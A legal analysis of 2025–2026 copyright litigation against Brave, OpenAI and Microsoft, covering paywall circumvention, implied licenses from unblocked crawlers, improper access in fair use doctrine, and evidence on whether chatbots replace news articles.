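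Brave promotes the blocker as a way to "Bypass Paywalls", according to the Daily News complaint quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Brave Sued by NYT, Daily News, Tribune, Sentinel* (2026). Slashdot's *The New York Times Sues Brave Web Browser For AI Scraping* (2026) adds that Brave advertises access to "hundreds of top publishers" through it. Because Brave publicly offers a way to bypass paywalls, the Times doesn't have to infer from a private message that one existed, as it does in the case against OpenAI.

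The publishers rely on section 1201(a)(1)(A) and also on (a)(2), which covers companies that supply tools "primarily designed or produced for the purpose of circumventing" an access control, or that market tools for that use. The name of Brave's feature is strong evidence of its purpose, but it doesn't prove that the paywalls are access controls. A browser setting can block a script or clear a meter's count, but it can't display text that the server never sent. So the blocker probably works best on the paywalls with the weakest claim to protection under section 1201.

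Much of the rest of the case concerns Brave's search index, which the publishers say Brave sells to AI companies. They say this could reduce their subscription, advertising and licensing revenue (Katz, 2026, *New York Times, Chicago Tribune Sue Brave Over AI Copyright Claims*). In a test by the Times, Brave's service returned 1,291 of an article's 1,295 words. That is good evidence of copying, but it doesn't show how Brave's crawler got the text.

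Novaknown's *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies* (2026) suggests that Brave's crawler reaches paywalled pages as Google's does, through the access publishers give search engines. Brave says it crawls only pages that Google's crawler may visit, but it has never disclosed its crawler's name. A server that sends the full article only to Google would have no obvious reason to send it to a crawler it can't identify. Either the article was open to everyone, or Brave's crawler got it in a way that Novaknown doesn't explain.

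Brave had not answered in court by November 3, and Bot Mutiny reports that it didn't immediately respond to reporters. Its earlier statements indicate how it may defend the index. In 2023 it described using the text of web pages as "a standard and expected feature" of search engines. Brave went to court first in March 2025, after News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, threatened to sue, and argued that indexing websites is fair use, according to Claims Journal (2025). News Corp sued in July 2026, accusing Brave of hiding its crawlers so that publishers can't block them (Tani, 2026, *News Corp accuses search engine Brave of AI copyright infringement*).

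Those arguments don't address the paywall blocker. Brave's closest response dates from 2016, when newspaper publishers objected to its ad blocking. In a statement reproduced by cryptonewz (2016), Brave said that browsers may "block, rearrange, mash-up" content from any source, as Safari's reader mode does. Applied to paywalls, the argument would be that readers may decide how their own computers display whatever a website sends them. That is a reasonable defense for hiding a box that covers an article, but it would be much less convincing if the blocker got text from the server by pretending to be a subscriber or a search engine.

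The suit has drawn little substantive public criticism. Jesse Dwyer, Perplexity's communications chief, accused the Times of "overpaying its attorneys and underpaying its journalists" and called the suit disinformation, but he didn't identify an error in the published remark. Perplexity is allegedly a customer of Brave, and the Times is suing Perplexity separately. McCarthy's objection to the YouTube rulings is more substantial, though it is weaker when a newspaper actually withholds an article from people who haven't paid.

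### Whether publishers gave permission by not blocking

Permission from the copyright owner defeats both circumvention and infringement claims. OpenAI argues that it had an implied license for copies that Browse made before the publishers blocked its software. The argument doesn't cover training, for which OpenAI uses a different crawler.

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT-User in March 2023, it said the software would obey robots.txt. Two lines in that file would have blocked it, according to PPC Land, and OpenAI also published the internet addresses its bots used. The Intercept blocked the software in January 2024, a few months before the Times added its hard block. The dates for the other publishers remain redacted.

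OpenAI relies on *Field v. Google* (2006). Blake Field, a lawyer, put his writings on a website and sued Google for showing stored copies of the pages. He knew how to tell Google not to store them and chose not to, partly so that he could sue. A federal court in Nevada held that his silence gave Google an implied license.

Like Field, the Times can't easily say it didn't know how to opt out, because its employees discussed OpenAI's announcement soon after it came out. But Field had invited the copying so he could sue over it, and Google was offering a familiar search feature, while the Times faced a new product that might answer readers' questions without sending them to its website. The Nevada decision also doesn't bind Stein. The Second Circuit has described implied licenses as narrow, typically arising when someone creates a work at another person's request and hands it over to be copied.

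According to PayAuthors, the publishers reply that they never had to opt out and that their lawsuits were objections in any case. The date of the Times's lawsuit seriously weakens OpenAI's argument, because a company can hardly claim permission from a newspaper that is suing it. The license would therefore have ended by December 27, 2023, months before the hard block. It would have covered only about nine months after the announcement, and OpenAI had suspended Browse for almost three of them.

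OpenAI's position also fits awkwardly with the robots.txt rulings in its favor. It benefits from Stein's conclusion that robots.txt is only a request, yet it wants him to treat the absence of that request as consent. The two positions don't strictly conflict, because a request can show what a site's owner wants without blocking crawlers. But few people would take the absence of a request to stay out as permission to copy the site's content.

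Even if Stein accepts the argument, the license may not extend to paywalled text. Leaving a crawler unblocked might imply permission to fetch what the website gives an ordinary visitor, but it would be odd to infer permission to get past a paywall too, since a paywall shows that the publisher wants visitors to pay.

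## Whether improper access counts against fair use

A judge in New York can count improper access against a fair use defense, but the main precedent gives such access little weight. If OpenAI got past the Times's paywall to collect training articles, that would weaken its defense somewhat. Under one California judge's reasoning, OpenAI could also be liable for taking the copies even if training on them was fair use. The leading cases involve a stolen manuscript, a leaked seminar manual and pirated books, so applying them to a newspaper's paywall takes some guesswork.

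Lawyers usually discuss improper access under the heading of bad faith, which covers both what a copier knew and what it did to get the work. The exchange about the hack is better evidence of what OpenAI knew than of what it did.

### From a stolen manuscript to a leaked manual

In 1979 The Nation, a political magazine, obtained former president Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs without permission and quickly published an article that quoted at least 300 words from them. Time magazine, which had bought the right to print the first excerpts, then canceled its own article and refused to pay the remaining $12,500. The Supreme Court ruled against The Nation in *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985). Under the first fair use factor, the Court considered whether the magazine had acted properly, noted that it had knowingly exploited a purloined manuscript, and wrote that fair use presupposes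 good faith and fair dealing.

Those words help the publishers, but the facts of the two cases are quite different. The Nation took away Ford's choice of when his memoirs would first appear and cost his publisher an identifiable sale. An article behind a paywall is already published, because the Times offers it to anyone who pays.

The Court started to back away from good faith in 1994. The rap group 2 Live Crew asked for permission to parody Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" and released the parody even though the song's publisher refused. In a footnote to *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music*, the Court wrote that a refusal doesn't count against fair use, since people may ask permission just to avoid a lawsuit. OpenAI can cite that footnote if the publishers argue that it went ahead after licensing talks failed. It is less useful against an accusation that OpenAI got past paywalls, because 2 Live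 Crew didn't have to get past anything to hear the song.

The Second Circuit's leading case on the subject is *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* (2004). NXIVM sold self-improvement seminars and made participants promise to keep its course manual secret. A former participant gave the manual to Rick Ross, who ran websites about cults and published two experts' reports that quoted it. The appeals court held that the trial judge should have asked whether Ross knew that his access was unauthorized or came from a violation of law or a breach of duty. Such knowledge would count against him under the first factor. The court then assumed that he did know and still sided with him, because the reports quoted the manual to criticize the seminars. Judge Dennis Jacobs wrote separately that bad faith should play no part in fair use.

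Under *NXIVM*, access can be improper without being illegal, so the publishers would not need to prove a violation of section 1201. Even a trick that falls short of circumvention could count against OpenAI. But the publishers would need to prove knowledge. For articles that came from Common Crawl, they would have to show that OpenAI knew the archive contained text from behind paywalls, which is harder than showing that an employee knew about a hack.

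In 2014 the Second Circuit again found fair use despite restricted access. Bloomberg had published a recording of an earnings call that the watchmaker Swatch held for invited analysts, without being invited itself. The call is more like a paywalled article than Ford's manuscript is, because Swatch let some people listen and kept others out. But Bloomberg was reporting financial news, and Swatch was not trying to sell the recording. The Times sells its articles, and OpenAI did not copy them to report on what the newspaper had said.

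### What binds Stein

In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court also called skepticism about the role of bad faith in fair use "justifiable." It quoted a 1990 article by Judge Pierre Leval, who later wrote the Second Circuit's opinion on Google's book scanning: "Copyright is not a privilege reserved for the well-behaved." But the Court expressly declined to decide whether good faith is generally a useful question. It held only that bad faith could not change the result in that case, because the other considerations favored Google so strongly.

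Stein has to follow the holdings of the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit. A trial judge may disregard a Second Circuit precedent only if a higher authority has overruled it or undermined it so badly that it clearly won't survive. The Supreme Court did neither when it left the question open, so *NXIVM* still binds Stein, including its instruction to consider how the defendant got the work. Federal judges in California face the same problem with an older Ninth Circuit rule requiring good faith. One of them decided in *Triller Fight Club v. H3 Podcast* (2023) that the rule had survived *Oracle*.

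OpenAI has a better argument in *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, the Supreme Court's 2023 decision about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince. The Court wrote that fair use depends on an objective inquiry into what the user did with the original, not on the user's subjective intent. If that applies to access too, Brockman's "ah nice" is irrelevant to fair use. But the Court was explaining how to tell whether a new work has a different purpose from the old one, and the case involved no dispute over how Warhol got the photograph he worked from. Whether a scraper used a false name or exploited a bug is also an objective fact, so *Warhol* weakens arguments about what OpenAI's employees felt more than arguments about what they did.

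If the publishers prove that OpenAI knowingly bypassed the paywall to collect articles, Judge Stein should count that against the company under the first fair use factor. But he would struggle to justify giving it much weight, because the Second Circuit assumed that Rick Ross had acted in bad faith and still ruled for him.

### Pirated books in Bartz and Kadrey

The two California rulings of June 2025 are the closest guides to how a judge might treat AI training data from an improper source. Both judges had much stronger evidence about how the data was acquired than anyone has published about the Times's paywall.

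In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections. One of its founders knew that the books were pirated. The company later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. It put the pirated and scanned copies in a central library and drew on it for training.

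Alsup treated the library and the training as separate uses. He held that training was fair. He also held that scanning the purchased books was fair, because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic then destroyed. But he rejected the defense for the pirated library. Anthropic had kept those books after deciding never to train on some of them, and its downloads displaced sales "copy for copy".

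He then suggested a broader rule that he did not need for his decision. He doubted that any defendant could explain why it was necessary to pirate a book it could have bought, even if it used the copy for training at once and threw it away. The broader rule matters more to the newspapers than the holding, which would require them to show that OpenAI kept articles for purposes besides training. Under the broader rule, the way OpenAI got an article could be enough.

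*Copywrong*, a commentary from the law firm MBHB, describes Alsup as concluding that bad faith has no role in fair use. That is roughly right, though he acknowledged in a footnote that the Ninth Circuit had yet to reconsider its own rule. He reasoned that what a copier "says or thinks or feels" matters only as evidence of what the copier does with the work. By that standard, the paywall exchange is relevant only if it helps explain how OpenAI took articles.

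Alsup also counted gaps in the record against Anthropic, because the company had resisted disclosing which copies it used for which purposes and was seeking judgment on a defense it had to prove. OpenAI is in a similar position on its own motion. If Stein agrees with Alsup that acquisition needs its own justification, the lack of a record of how the company got a particular article could count against OpenAI. That would partly offset the publishers' difficulty in tracing copies.

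Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took a different view of piracy in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licenses for books. It abandoned those talks after confirming that the pirate collection LibGen already held most of the books available from certain publishers, and it trained on the pirated copies instead. Meta downloaded at least 666 copies of books by the thirteen authors who sued.

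Chhabria agreed with Alsup that downloading a book is a different use from training on it. But he held that a court must judge the download by its ultimate purpose, and since training was highly transformative, so was the downloading. He thought calling the downloads piracy "begs the question", because a fair use analysis is meant to determine whether the copying was unlawful.

He still treated the source as relevant, however. He considered bad faith under the first factor and found that it "doesn't move the needle" in that case. In his view, good faith concerns the copier's morality, while fair use depends on whether the copying benefits the public without replacing the original. He also thought it would matter if Meta's downloads had helped the pirate sites, for example by bringing them advertising revenue, but the authors had no evidence of that.

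The plaintiffs argued that Meta would otherwise have had to buy the books. Chhabria replied that a few lost sales to AI developers were not the kind of market harm that could outweigh such a transformative use. Alsup had counted the same kind of loss heavily against Anthropic. The two judges disagreed more about whether avoiding a purchase should count against a company whose eventual use is lawful than about the facts of piracy.

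Both judges relied on Second Circuit decisions, which do bind Stein. Alsup drew on *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which an oil company's researchers photocopied journal articles for their personal files. The company argued that the copying served research, but the court looked at what the researchers did with the copies and found that the copying was not fair use. Chhabria relied on the Google Books decision, in which the court judged the scanning of whole books by the search tool it made possible.

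Neither precedent resolves the disagreement, because Texaco had paid for its original journals and Google had borrowed its books from libraries that owned them. Google Books shows that a transformative purpose can justify copying a whole work, but it doesn't establish that the same purpose excuses taking the work from someone who had no right to provide it. Stein could follow either judge without contradicting the Second Circuit.

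### The appeals since 2025

Appeals courts have not resolved the question of improper access either. Anthropic settled before the trial on its pirated library. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the $1.5 billion settlement won approval in July 2026, so the Ninth Circuit is unlikely to review Alsup's distinction between the library and the training.

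In July, Chhabria refused to let the authors suing Meta appeal the part of his ruling about downloads before the rest of their case finishes, according to the copyright news site Copyhype (2026). For now, the Ninth Circuit will not decide whether a later fair use excuses copying from a pirate site.

The Third Circuit ruled on AI training in 2026. Ross Intelligence, a legal research startup, had trained a search engine using headnotes from Westlaw, a rival database owned by Thomson Reuters. Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion, and Thomson Reuters writes them. Thomson Reuters had refused Ross Intelligence a license, so the startup paid a contractor whose staff used thousands of headnotes to write training questions.

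That history led the judges to ask at the June argument whether bad faith should count in fair use analysis at all. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Ross's lawyer cited *Campbell* and said bad faith was irrelevant. Thomson Reuters answered that if bad faith ever mattered, it mattered in this case.

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that Ross's use of Westlaw headnotes was not fair (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). Montgomery-Reeves summed up the reasons as Ross's ambition to compete directly with Westlaw and its use of the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Neither reason depends on how Ross got the headnotes. The court also stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content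 Fight*. The decision doesn't bind Stein, and it helps the newspapers more on competition than on access.

Stein may have to address pirated sources before he reaches paywalls. Law360 reported that in October 2025 a Manhattan federal judge let book authors in the combined OpenAI litigation keep their claims that the company had downloaded books from illegal online sources. If Stein treats that downloading as a separate use in the fair use analysis, the newspapers could ask him to do the same with articles taken from behind a paywall.

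### The Copyright Office and Matthew Sag

The U.S. Copyright Office took a middle position in May 2025, a month before the California rulings. In a prepublication version of its report on generative AI training, it concluded that knowingly using a dataset of pirated or illegally accessed works should weigh against fair use "without being determinative". It also concluded that companies go beyond the established boundaries of fair use when they use vast numbers of works commercially to produce competing content, especially if they got the works through illegal access.

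Like *NXIVM*, the Office's position requires knowledge and treats access as one consideration among several. But the Office's phrase "illegally accessed" is narrower than "unauthorized". A crawler that receives a full article and never runs the script that hides it may lack the newspaper's permission without breaking any law. The Office's wording might not cover that article, but *NXIVM* could if OpenAI knew what it was taking.

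Stein doesn't have to follow the Copyright Office's report and may give it only as much weight as he finds its reasoning deserves. The issue remains despite the Justice Department's later statement supporting OpenAI. Revera's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case* lists lawful acquisition of data as a separate risk for AI companies.

A third approach considers improper access under the fourth fair use factor, which concerns market effects. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) argues that OpenAI's acquisition of training material from "unsavory sources" belongs under this factor and is not a distinct use, and that lawful access "may be relevant" to the factor in appropriate circumstances. Sag, who teaches law at Emory University, submitted the brief on October 29 in support of neither side. His willingness to consider lawful access is notable because he views AI training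 as highly transformative and says elsewhere that he broadly agrees with most of what the Justice Department told the court.

Under Sag's approach, Stein would ask whether taking articles without paying for access harmed the market for them, and would not have to judge anyone's morals. This fits the purpose of the fourth factor better than a general objection to bad behavior, and the publishers could try to prove the harm with figures.

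It also limits what newspapers could recover from the argument. Sag rejects the idea that copyright owners can control markets for transformative uses, and he distinguishes licenses that grant access from a broader market for training rights. A newspaper could therefore complain that OpenAI avoided paying for access to an article, but not that it avoided paying for permission to train on it. The two prices could differ enormously.

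### What the two sides argued in October

According to PayAuthors' summary of their October brief, the publishers cite *Warhol* to argue that copying needs a justification, and they say the defendants' experts gave up that justification by admitting that the models didn't need news. The summary includes no argument about paywalls or bad faith.

Alsup rejected a similar argument in *Bartz*. He accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models on other books, or on none, but held that copying need only be reasonably necessary to a fair use, not strictly necessary. If Stein agrees, the experts' admissions won't defeat the defense for training. The publishers would do better to focus on whether bypassing a paywall was necessary, since a company may have a good reason to want news articles but no good reason to bypass a paywall when it could have paid for access.

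In their September brief, the publishers already presented acquisition as the first of five stages of copying. This fits Alsup's approach, in which the first copy needs its own defense. Stein could accept the publishers' division without following Alsup, since Chhabria also treated the download as a separate act but judged it by what came next.

According to PayAuthors, OpenAI relies on both California rulings to argue that training is transformative, and it distinguishes its case from the one the Third Circuit decided. On access, OpenAI mainly disputes the facts. It denies that it bypassed paywalls and says it did not fine-tune GPT-3 on the *New York Times* Annotated Corpus. Fine-tuning is additional training on a chosen set of examples after a model has learned from its main dataset.

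The denial about the corpus covers only one method of training and one model. If OpenAI knowingly broke the corpus's research license, the publishers could call that a breach of duty under *NXIVM*. They would then have a more identifiable set of articles than the paywall exchange gives them.

### One article copied past a paywall

Suppose that in 2018 an OpenAI engineer wanted a Times investigation for a training dataset. The newspaper's server sent the full text only to subscribers and Google. The engineer disguised the scraper as Google's crawler, copied the article and kept the file, knowing the Times had not agreed to this. OpenAI trained a model on the article, and the model never reproduces it. Suppose also that Stein would consider the training fair use if OpenAI had copied the same article from an open page.

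| Approach | How the trick counts | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| *NXIVM* | Against OpenAI under the first factor, but lightly | Still fair use |
| Alsup's holding | As a separate use if OpenAI kept the file for purposes besides training | Training is fair, but keeping the file may infringe |
| Alsup's broader suggestion | As copying that OpenAI could have avoided by getting the article lawfully | The first copy infringes, even if OpenAI deleted it the next day |
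| Chhabria | Barely, because training was the purpose | Still fair use, unless the Times proves enough market harm |
| Copyright Office | Against OpenAI if the access was illegal | Probably still fair use |
| Sag | As possible harm to the market for access | Depends on the evidence of harm |

Only Alsup's approach makes the engineer's trick a likely basis for liability by itself. Even under his holding, the result depends on why OpenAI kept the file. If the company stored the article only to repeat or check the training, it could argue that the storage was part of the training use. If employees also used the file as a reference copy in place of a subscription, OpenAI would be in much the same position as Anthropic with its library.

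The other approaches matter most in a close case. If Stein thought the arguments about training were almost evenly balanced, knowing use of a forged crawler name could tip the decision against OpenAI under *NXIVM* or the Copyright Office's view. If he thought training on news was plainly unfair, OpenAI would be liable for the article however the company obtained it. The forged name would then matter mainly to whether the infringement was willful, a question Alsup also left for trial.

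Sag's approach requires a price for access. Suppose a subscription costs $300 a year and would have let the engineer read the whole archive. If 1,000 AI developers each avoided buying one, the Times would lose $300,000 a year, a small sum for a newspaper of its size. The publishers would answer that a reader's subscription doesn't permit mass scraping, so the right comparison is the price of bulk access. OpenAI would reply that the bulk price includes permission to train, which it says it doesn't need. To settle this, the court would have to separate the value of delivering the articles from the value of the right to use them.

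The answer changes again if Common Crawl copied the article and OpenAI downloaded it from the archive. In that case, no OpenAI engineer deceived the Times, and the company may not have known that the page had a paywall. Under *NXIVM*, improper access would probably carry no weight without proof that OpenAI knew about it. Alsup's broader suggestion might still apply, since OpenAI could have sought the article from the Times, but he was describing pirate sites that Anthropic knew to be illegal, and the reason to avoid a general web archive is less obvious.

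### How far a paywall resembles a pirate library

The comparison works best for an article that only paying Times readers can get. Anyone who takes it without paying gets something the newspaper was trying to sell, just as Anthropic got books it could have bought. Alsup objected that planning to make fair use of a work doesn't entitle anyone to a free copy. That objection doesn't depend on whether the work is a book or a newspaper article.

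However, a scraper that gets past a paywall usually copies the text from the publisher's own server, whereas a pirate library distributes copies it had no right to make. Chhabria's concern that downloads might support a pirate site doesn't arise, because the Times runs the site. There is also no equivalent of Meta's file-sharing software, which may have uploaded parts of pirated books to strangers while downloading them. The authors' separate claim over that uploading survived Chhabria's fair use ruling.

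A person who buys a printed book owns that copy and can keep it, resell it or cut it up. Alsup relied on that ownership when he approved Anthropic's scanning. A newspaper subscription, by contrast, normally gives a reader access only while the subscription lasts, under terms that restrict copying. OpenAI could not have bought every article in the Times's archive the way Anthropic later bought used books. It would have needed an agreement with the Times, which could have refused.

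That difference could help either side. OpenAI can argue that it had no simple way to buy the articles lawfully, so Alsup's reasoning about avoidable piracy doesn't apply. The publishers can answer that the lack of a purchase option doesn't give a company the right to take the articles anyway. Alsup did distinguish *NXIVM* partly because Rick Ross could not have bought the seminar manual. But Ross needed that particular manual to criticize it, whereas OpenAI wanted articles in bulk and could have used others.

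Many paywalls are also much less strict than a bookstore's checkout. Opening an eleventh article in a month with a ten-article allowance is less serious than downloading five million books from LibGen. A scraper that got around the same limit a million times would be harder to excuse, because the allowance would not explain access at that scale. Stein would need to know how the articles were accessed, and how many, before he could learn much from the comparison.

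The analogy is also weak on the purpose of the collection. Anthropic described its library as a permanent resource for various uses, and its engineers searched it and opened books in it. OpenAI built WebText to train GPT-2. No press account of the unsealed brief describes employees using such a dataset as a general reference library, so on the published evidence it looks more like Meta's training data than Anthropic's library. Alsup's approach would be more threatening to OpenAI if there were evidence that the company stored articles for other products.

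Access is likely to matter more for Browse. In written questions in 2025, Senator Amy Klobuchar suggested that news summaries made by scraping articles in real time, sometimes past paywalls, might not be fair use. Lee (2025), a law professor at Santa Clara University, replied that the Times's case raises this question. Neither California ruling resolves it. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege that the chatbot gave users infringing copies, and Meta's model could reproduce no more than about 50 words from the books at issue.

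If Browse got past a paywall and then told the user most of what the article said, OpenAI would have obtained the article for someone who wanted to read the news. It couldn't defend that access as a step toward teaching a model how language works. Even a judge who followed Chhabria would have to judge the access by its purpose, which would be much closer to providing the news that the Times charges people to read. The publishers would still need to separate protected wording from facts and show that Browse received the full article instead of a search snippet.

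## Whether AI products replace the articles they use

The publishers have a better chance of defeating OpenAI's fair use defense with the fourth factor, market harm, than with the paywall exchange. The exchange doesn't identify any article that OpenAI took, while evidence that people use chatbots instead of news sites could apply to much of what the publishers sell. But the best of that evidence concerns Microsoft's products and grounding, so it weakens OpenAI's defense of training less.

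### Which losses count

A publisher can lose money to an AI company in three ways. Readers may stop visiting or subscribing because a chatbot tells them what they wanted to know. The company may use articles without paying a license fee. Cheap AI-written articles may draw away readers and advertisers even if they don't copy any passage. This last theory is called market dilution.

Courts don't count every lost sale against fair use. In the Google Books case, the Second Circuit imagined a student who needs to know the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio and finds it in a snippet from a biography. The student no longer needs the book, but the biographer has no copyright claim over that lost sale, because copyright protects the wording and not the date. The court added that "some loss of sales" isn't enough and that the effect on the market has to be meaningful or significant.

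OpenAI applies this reasoning to news in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company objects that the publishers' experts call ChatGPT a substitute because it meets users' "demand for information".

The publishers can reply that copying whole articles to build a competing product harms their market even if the product's answers contain only facts. The Third Circuit's September ruling against Ross Intelligence gives them some support, because Ross lost even though its search engine showed users court opinions, not Westlaw's headnotes. But a legal search engine competes more directly with Westlaw than a chatbot that also writes computer code competes with a newspaper.

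Judges also ask what would happen if many companies did what the defendant did. The publishers can therefore rely on future harm, but they would need more than a prediction to prove it.

### Clicks from Copilot and Bing

Davies and Guaglione report that Microsoft recorded click-through rates for the Times and Daily News websites that were 83 to 93 percent lower in its chatbot, Copilot, than in Bing search. A click-through rate is the share of a link's appearances that lead to a click. If a link to the Times got 100 clicks for every 1,000 appearances in Bing, it would get 7 to 17 in Copilot.

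Microsoft collected these figures itself, so it can't dismiss them as the work of the publishers' hired experts. They strongly suggest that Copilot's users seldom visit the news sites it links to, but they don't show how many visits the publishers lost, because that also depends on how often each product displays a link. If users are 83 percent less likely to click a link in Copilot than in Bing, Copilot would have to display links to the Times about 6 times as often to send it the same number of readers. If they are 93 percent less likely, it would have to display them about 14 times as often. A chatbot that attaches several citations to every answer might make up some of the difference.

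The two groups of users may also want different things. Someone who wants to read the Times's review of a play will probably search for it, while someone who wants to know when the play closes may ask Copilot. The second person was less likely to read an article anyway, so part of the gap would exist even if Copilot replaced no reading.

A randomized experiment would avoid this problem by giving similar people either an AI answer or ordinary links. PPC Land mentions a randomized estimate that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cut clicks to publishers by 39.8 percent. This is better evidence that an AI answer causes people to click less, but it concerns another company's product. A chatbot could have a larger effect because AI Overviews leaves the ordinary search results on the page.

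Neither kind of comparison can separate losses caused by facts from losses caused by copied wording. The Times might lose a click because Copilot gave a play's closing date or because it reproduced most of the review, and only the second loss clearly counts under copyright law. To tell them apart, Stein would need to compare Copilot's answers with the articles it used.

A court in the same federal district has considered click-through evidence before. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), Judge Denise Cote ruled against a service that scraped news articles and sent excerpts to paying customers. She noted that customers rarely clicked through to the articles, which undercut Meltwater's claim to be a search engine that helped people find them. But Meltwater's customers received the Associated Press's own sentences, whereas OpenAI says Browse writes answers in new words and limits how many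 words it takes from any one source. OpenAI's news brief cites *Meltwater* only to argue about implied licenses.

The comparison between Copilot and Bing has little to do with training. Copilot's links come from grounding, and a model that had never trained on a Times article could still summarize one it fetched. The figures are also about Microsoft, though an OpenAI engineer predicted that users wouldn't click on links, which suggests the company expected something similar from ChatGPT.

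### Nadella's testimony

Davies and Guaglione report that Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, one of the defendants, testified under oath that conversing with chatbots "has substituted" for going to the underlying source. He explained that the AI platform gives people the information "right there". Turley called AI products "largely substitutive" in a message, but Nadella also identified what the chatbot replaces.

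But he was describing a visit to a website, not the wording of an article. The quotation also omits words from the middle that could broaden or narrow its meaning.

The publishers also quote Microsoft's lead counsel, who said chatbots have the advantage of being "actually designed to answer your question" instead of supplying links, according to MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026). The quote helps the publishers show that Microsoft intended to make some visits unnecessary, though few people would have doubted that.

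They also cite figures from the chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. In 2015, Google scraped two pages for every visitor it sent back. By June 2025, Google scraped 18 pages per visitor and OpenAI scraped 1,500, PPC Land reports. These ratios show how little traffic publishers get in return for letting crawlers in. They are poor evidence of lost readers, because OpenAI's ratio would double if its crawlers fetched twice as many pages, even if readers behaved as before.

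### How often ChatGPT repeats an article

OpenAI's strongest evidence is about regurgitation. If ChatGPT almost never gives users the text of an article, they can't be using it to read articles for free. OpenAI describes four sets of tests in its brief:

| Who ran the test | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | Searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' works | 24 verbatim passages |
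| OpenAI's expert | Asked about 710 randomly chosen works and collected more than 68,000 outputs | No regurgitation |
| OpenAI's expert | Sent more than 9,400 prompts designed to extract 19 works, one from each outlet | On average, 2.3 percent of a work's content |
| Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | Sent more than 250 million prompts, using some models and settings that ChatGPT's users can't reach | Parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works, and on average under 4.4 percent of each of those |

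Finding 24 passages in 20 million chats works out to 1.2 per million, or 0.00012 percent. OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models. If a billion people each had one conversation a day, and the sample was typical, ChatGPT would repeat a passage from the publishers' works about 1,200 times a day. Those passages would be spread across millions of articles, which is too little to replace a newspaper.

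The publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates. For the Times and the Daily News group, the rate was 0.00011 percent, which would be 22 passages in 20 million chats. For The Intercept, it was 0.000002 percent, which would be less than half a passage in 20 million chats, so its expert must have searched a larger set. PPC Land mentions a total of 108 million conversations in the experts' reports.

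The rate would be higher if OpenAI counted only chats about the news. Most people who ask ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet have no use for a Times article, but their chats still lower the rate. If one chat in 1,000 were about a subject the publishers' articles covered, the 24 passages would come from 20,000 relevant chats. The rate would then be 0.12 percent, which is a thousand times higher but still low.

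The longest passages that OpenAI reports from the chat logs are 29 and 43 words, or about one or two sentences. The order of its citations suggests that these figures come from the analyses for the Center for Investigative Reporting and Ziff Davis, so they may not be the longest for the Times. The Times and the other publishers have asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats because of the deleted logs (New York Times, 2026).

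The test of 710 works doesn't depend on those logs. It is good evidence that ordinary questions about an old article don't make ChatGPT recite it. But a random sample can miss rare cases. Although none turned up in this one, a common statistical rule of thumb implies that the share of works ChatGPT would repeat under the same test could be as high as 3 divided by 710, or about 0.4 percent. That would be more than 45,000 of the 10.8 million works in the suit.

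The publishers' 250 million prompts are less useful as evidence about readers, because no ordinary person would go to that much trouble to avoid paying for a newspaper. They better support the claim that the models store some text from the articles. If the 2.6 percent ceiling applies to the Times's 6 million articles, the experts could have extracted parts of up to 157,000 of them. But 4.4 percent of an 800-word article is only 35 words. OpenAI compares the 4.4 percent to the 16 percent of a book that the plaintiffs' experts pieced together from snippets in the Google Books case, which Google won.

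A few long passages may not show up in an average. According to a separate brief by OpenAI (2026), the plaintiffs' expert in the authors' half of the litigation needed more than 5.3 million attempts to get three excerpts longer than 300 words, all from George R. R. Martin's popular book *A Game of Thrones*. The longest was 1,899 words. News articles that many websites have copied could be similar exceptions.

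None of these tests counts close summaries, and the chat logs come from ChatGPT, not Copilot. This evidence makes it hard for the publishers to argue that ChatGPT replaces the wording of their old articles, but it doesn't rebut the complaint that people read a chatbot's summary of today's news and never open the newspaper.

### Traffic and revenue since ChatGPT

Avi Goldfarb, an economist working for OpenAI, tested that complaint more directly. He used data on individuals to see whether adopting ChatGPT changed how often they visited the publishers' websites, and found no effect. He didn't have enough individual data for The Intercept or the Center for Investigative Reporting, so he examined their overall traffic and again found no effect.

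Following individuals is better than comparing a newspaper's traffic before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, because a presidential election can raise traffic for everyone and hide a loss. But people choose whether to adopt ChatGPT. If those who start using it are also becoming more curious about the world, they might visit news sites more often, offsetting any visits that ChatGPT replaces. A finding of "no effect" also depends on how small an effect the data could detect, and OpenAI doesn't give that figure in the public text of its brief.

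Goldfarb's result is especially useful to OpenAI because he measured the total effect of using ChatGPT on visits, so he didn't have to separate visits lost to copied wording from visits lost to facts. If ChatGPT causes no loss of visits, it can't cause one through infringement. But his study concerns ChatGPT, so it doesn't contradict Microsoft's figures for Copilot. Steady visits also don't rule out lost subscriptions, because a person could open the Times's website as often as before but decide that it is no longer worth paying for.

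The publishers' experts criticize Goldfarb's analysis, but OpenAI says they have no study of their own. In October the publishers again relied on the defendants' burden of proof, according to PayAuthors. That is risky when the other side has a study, because Stein can't give much weight to a list of possible flaws if nobody shows that correcting them would change the result.

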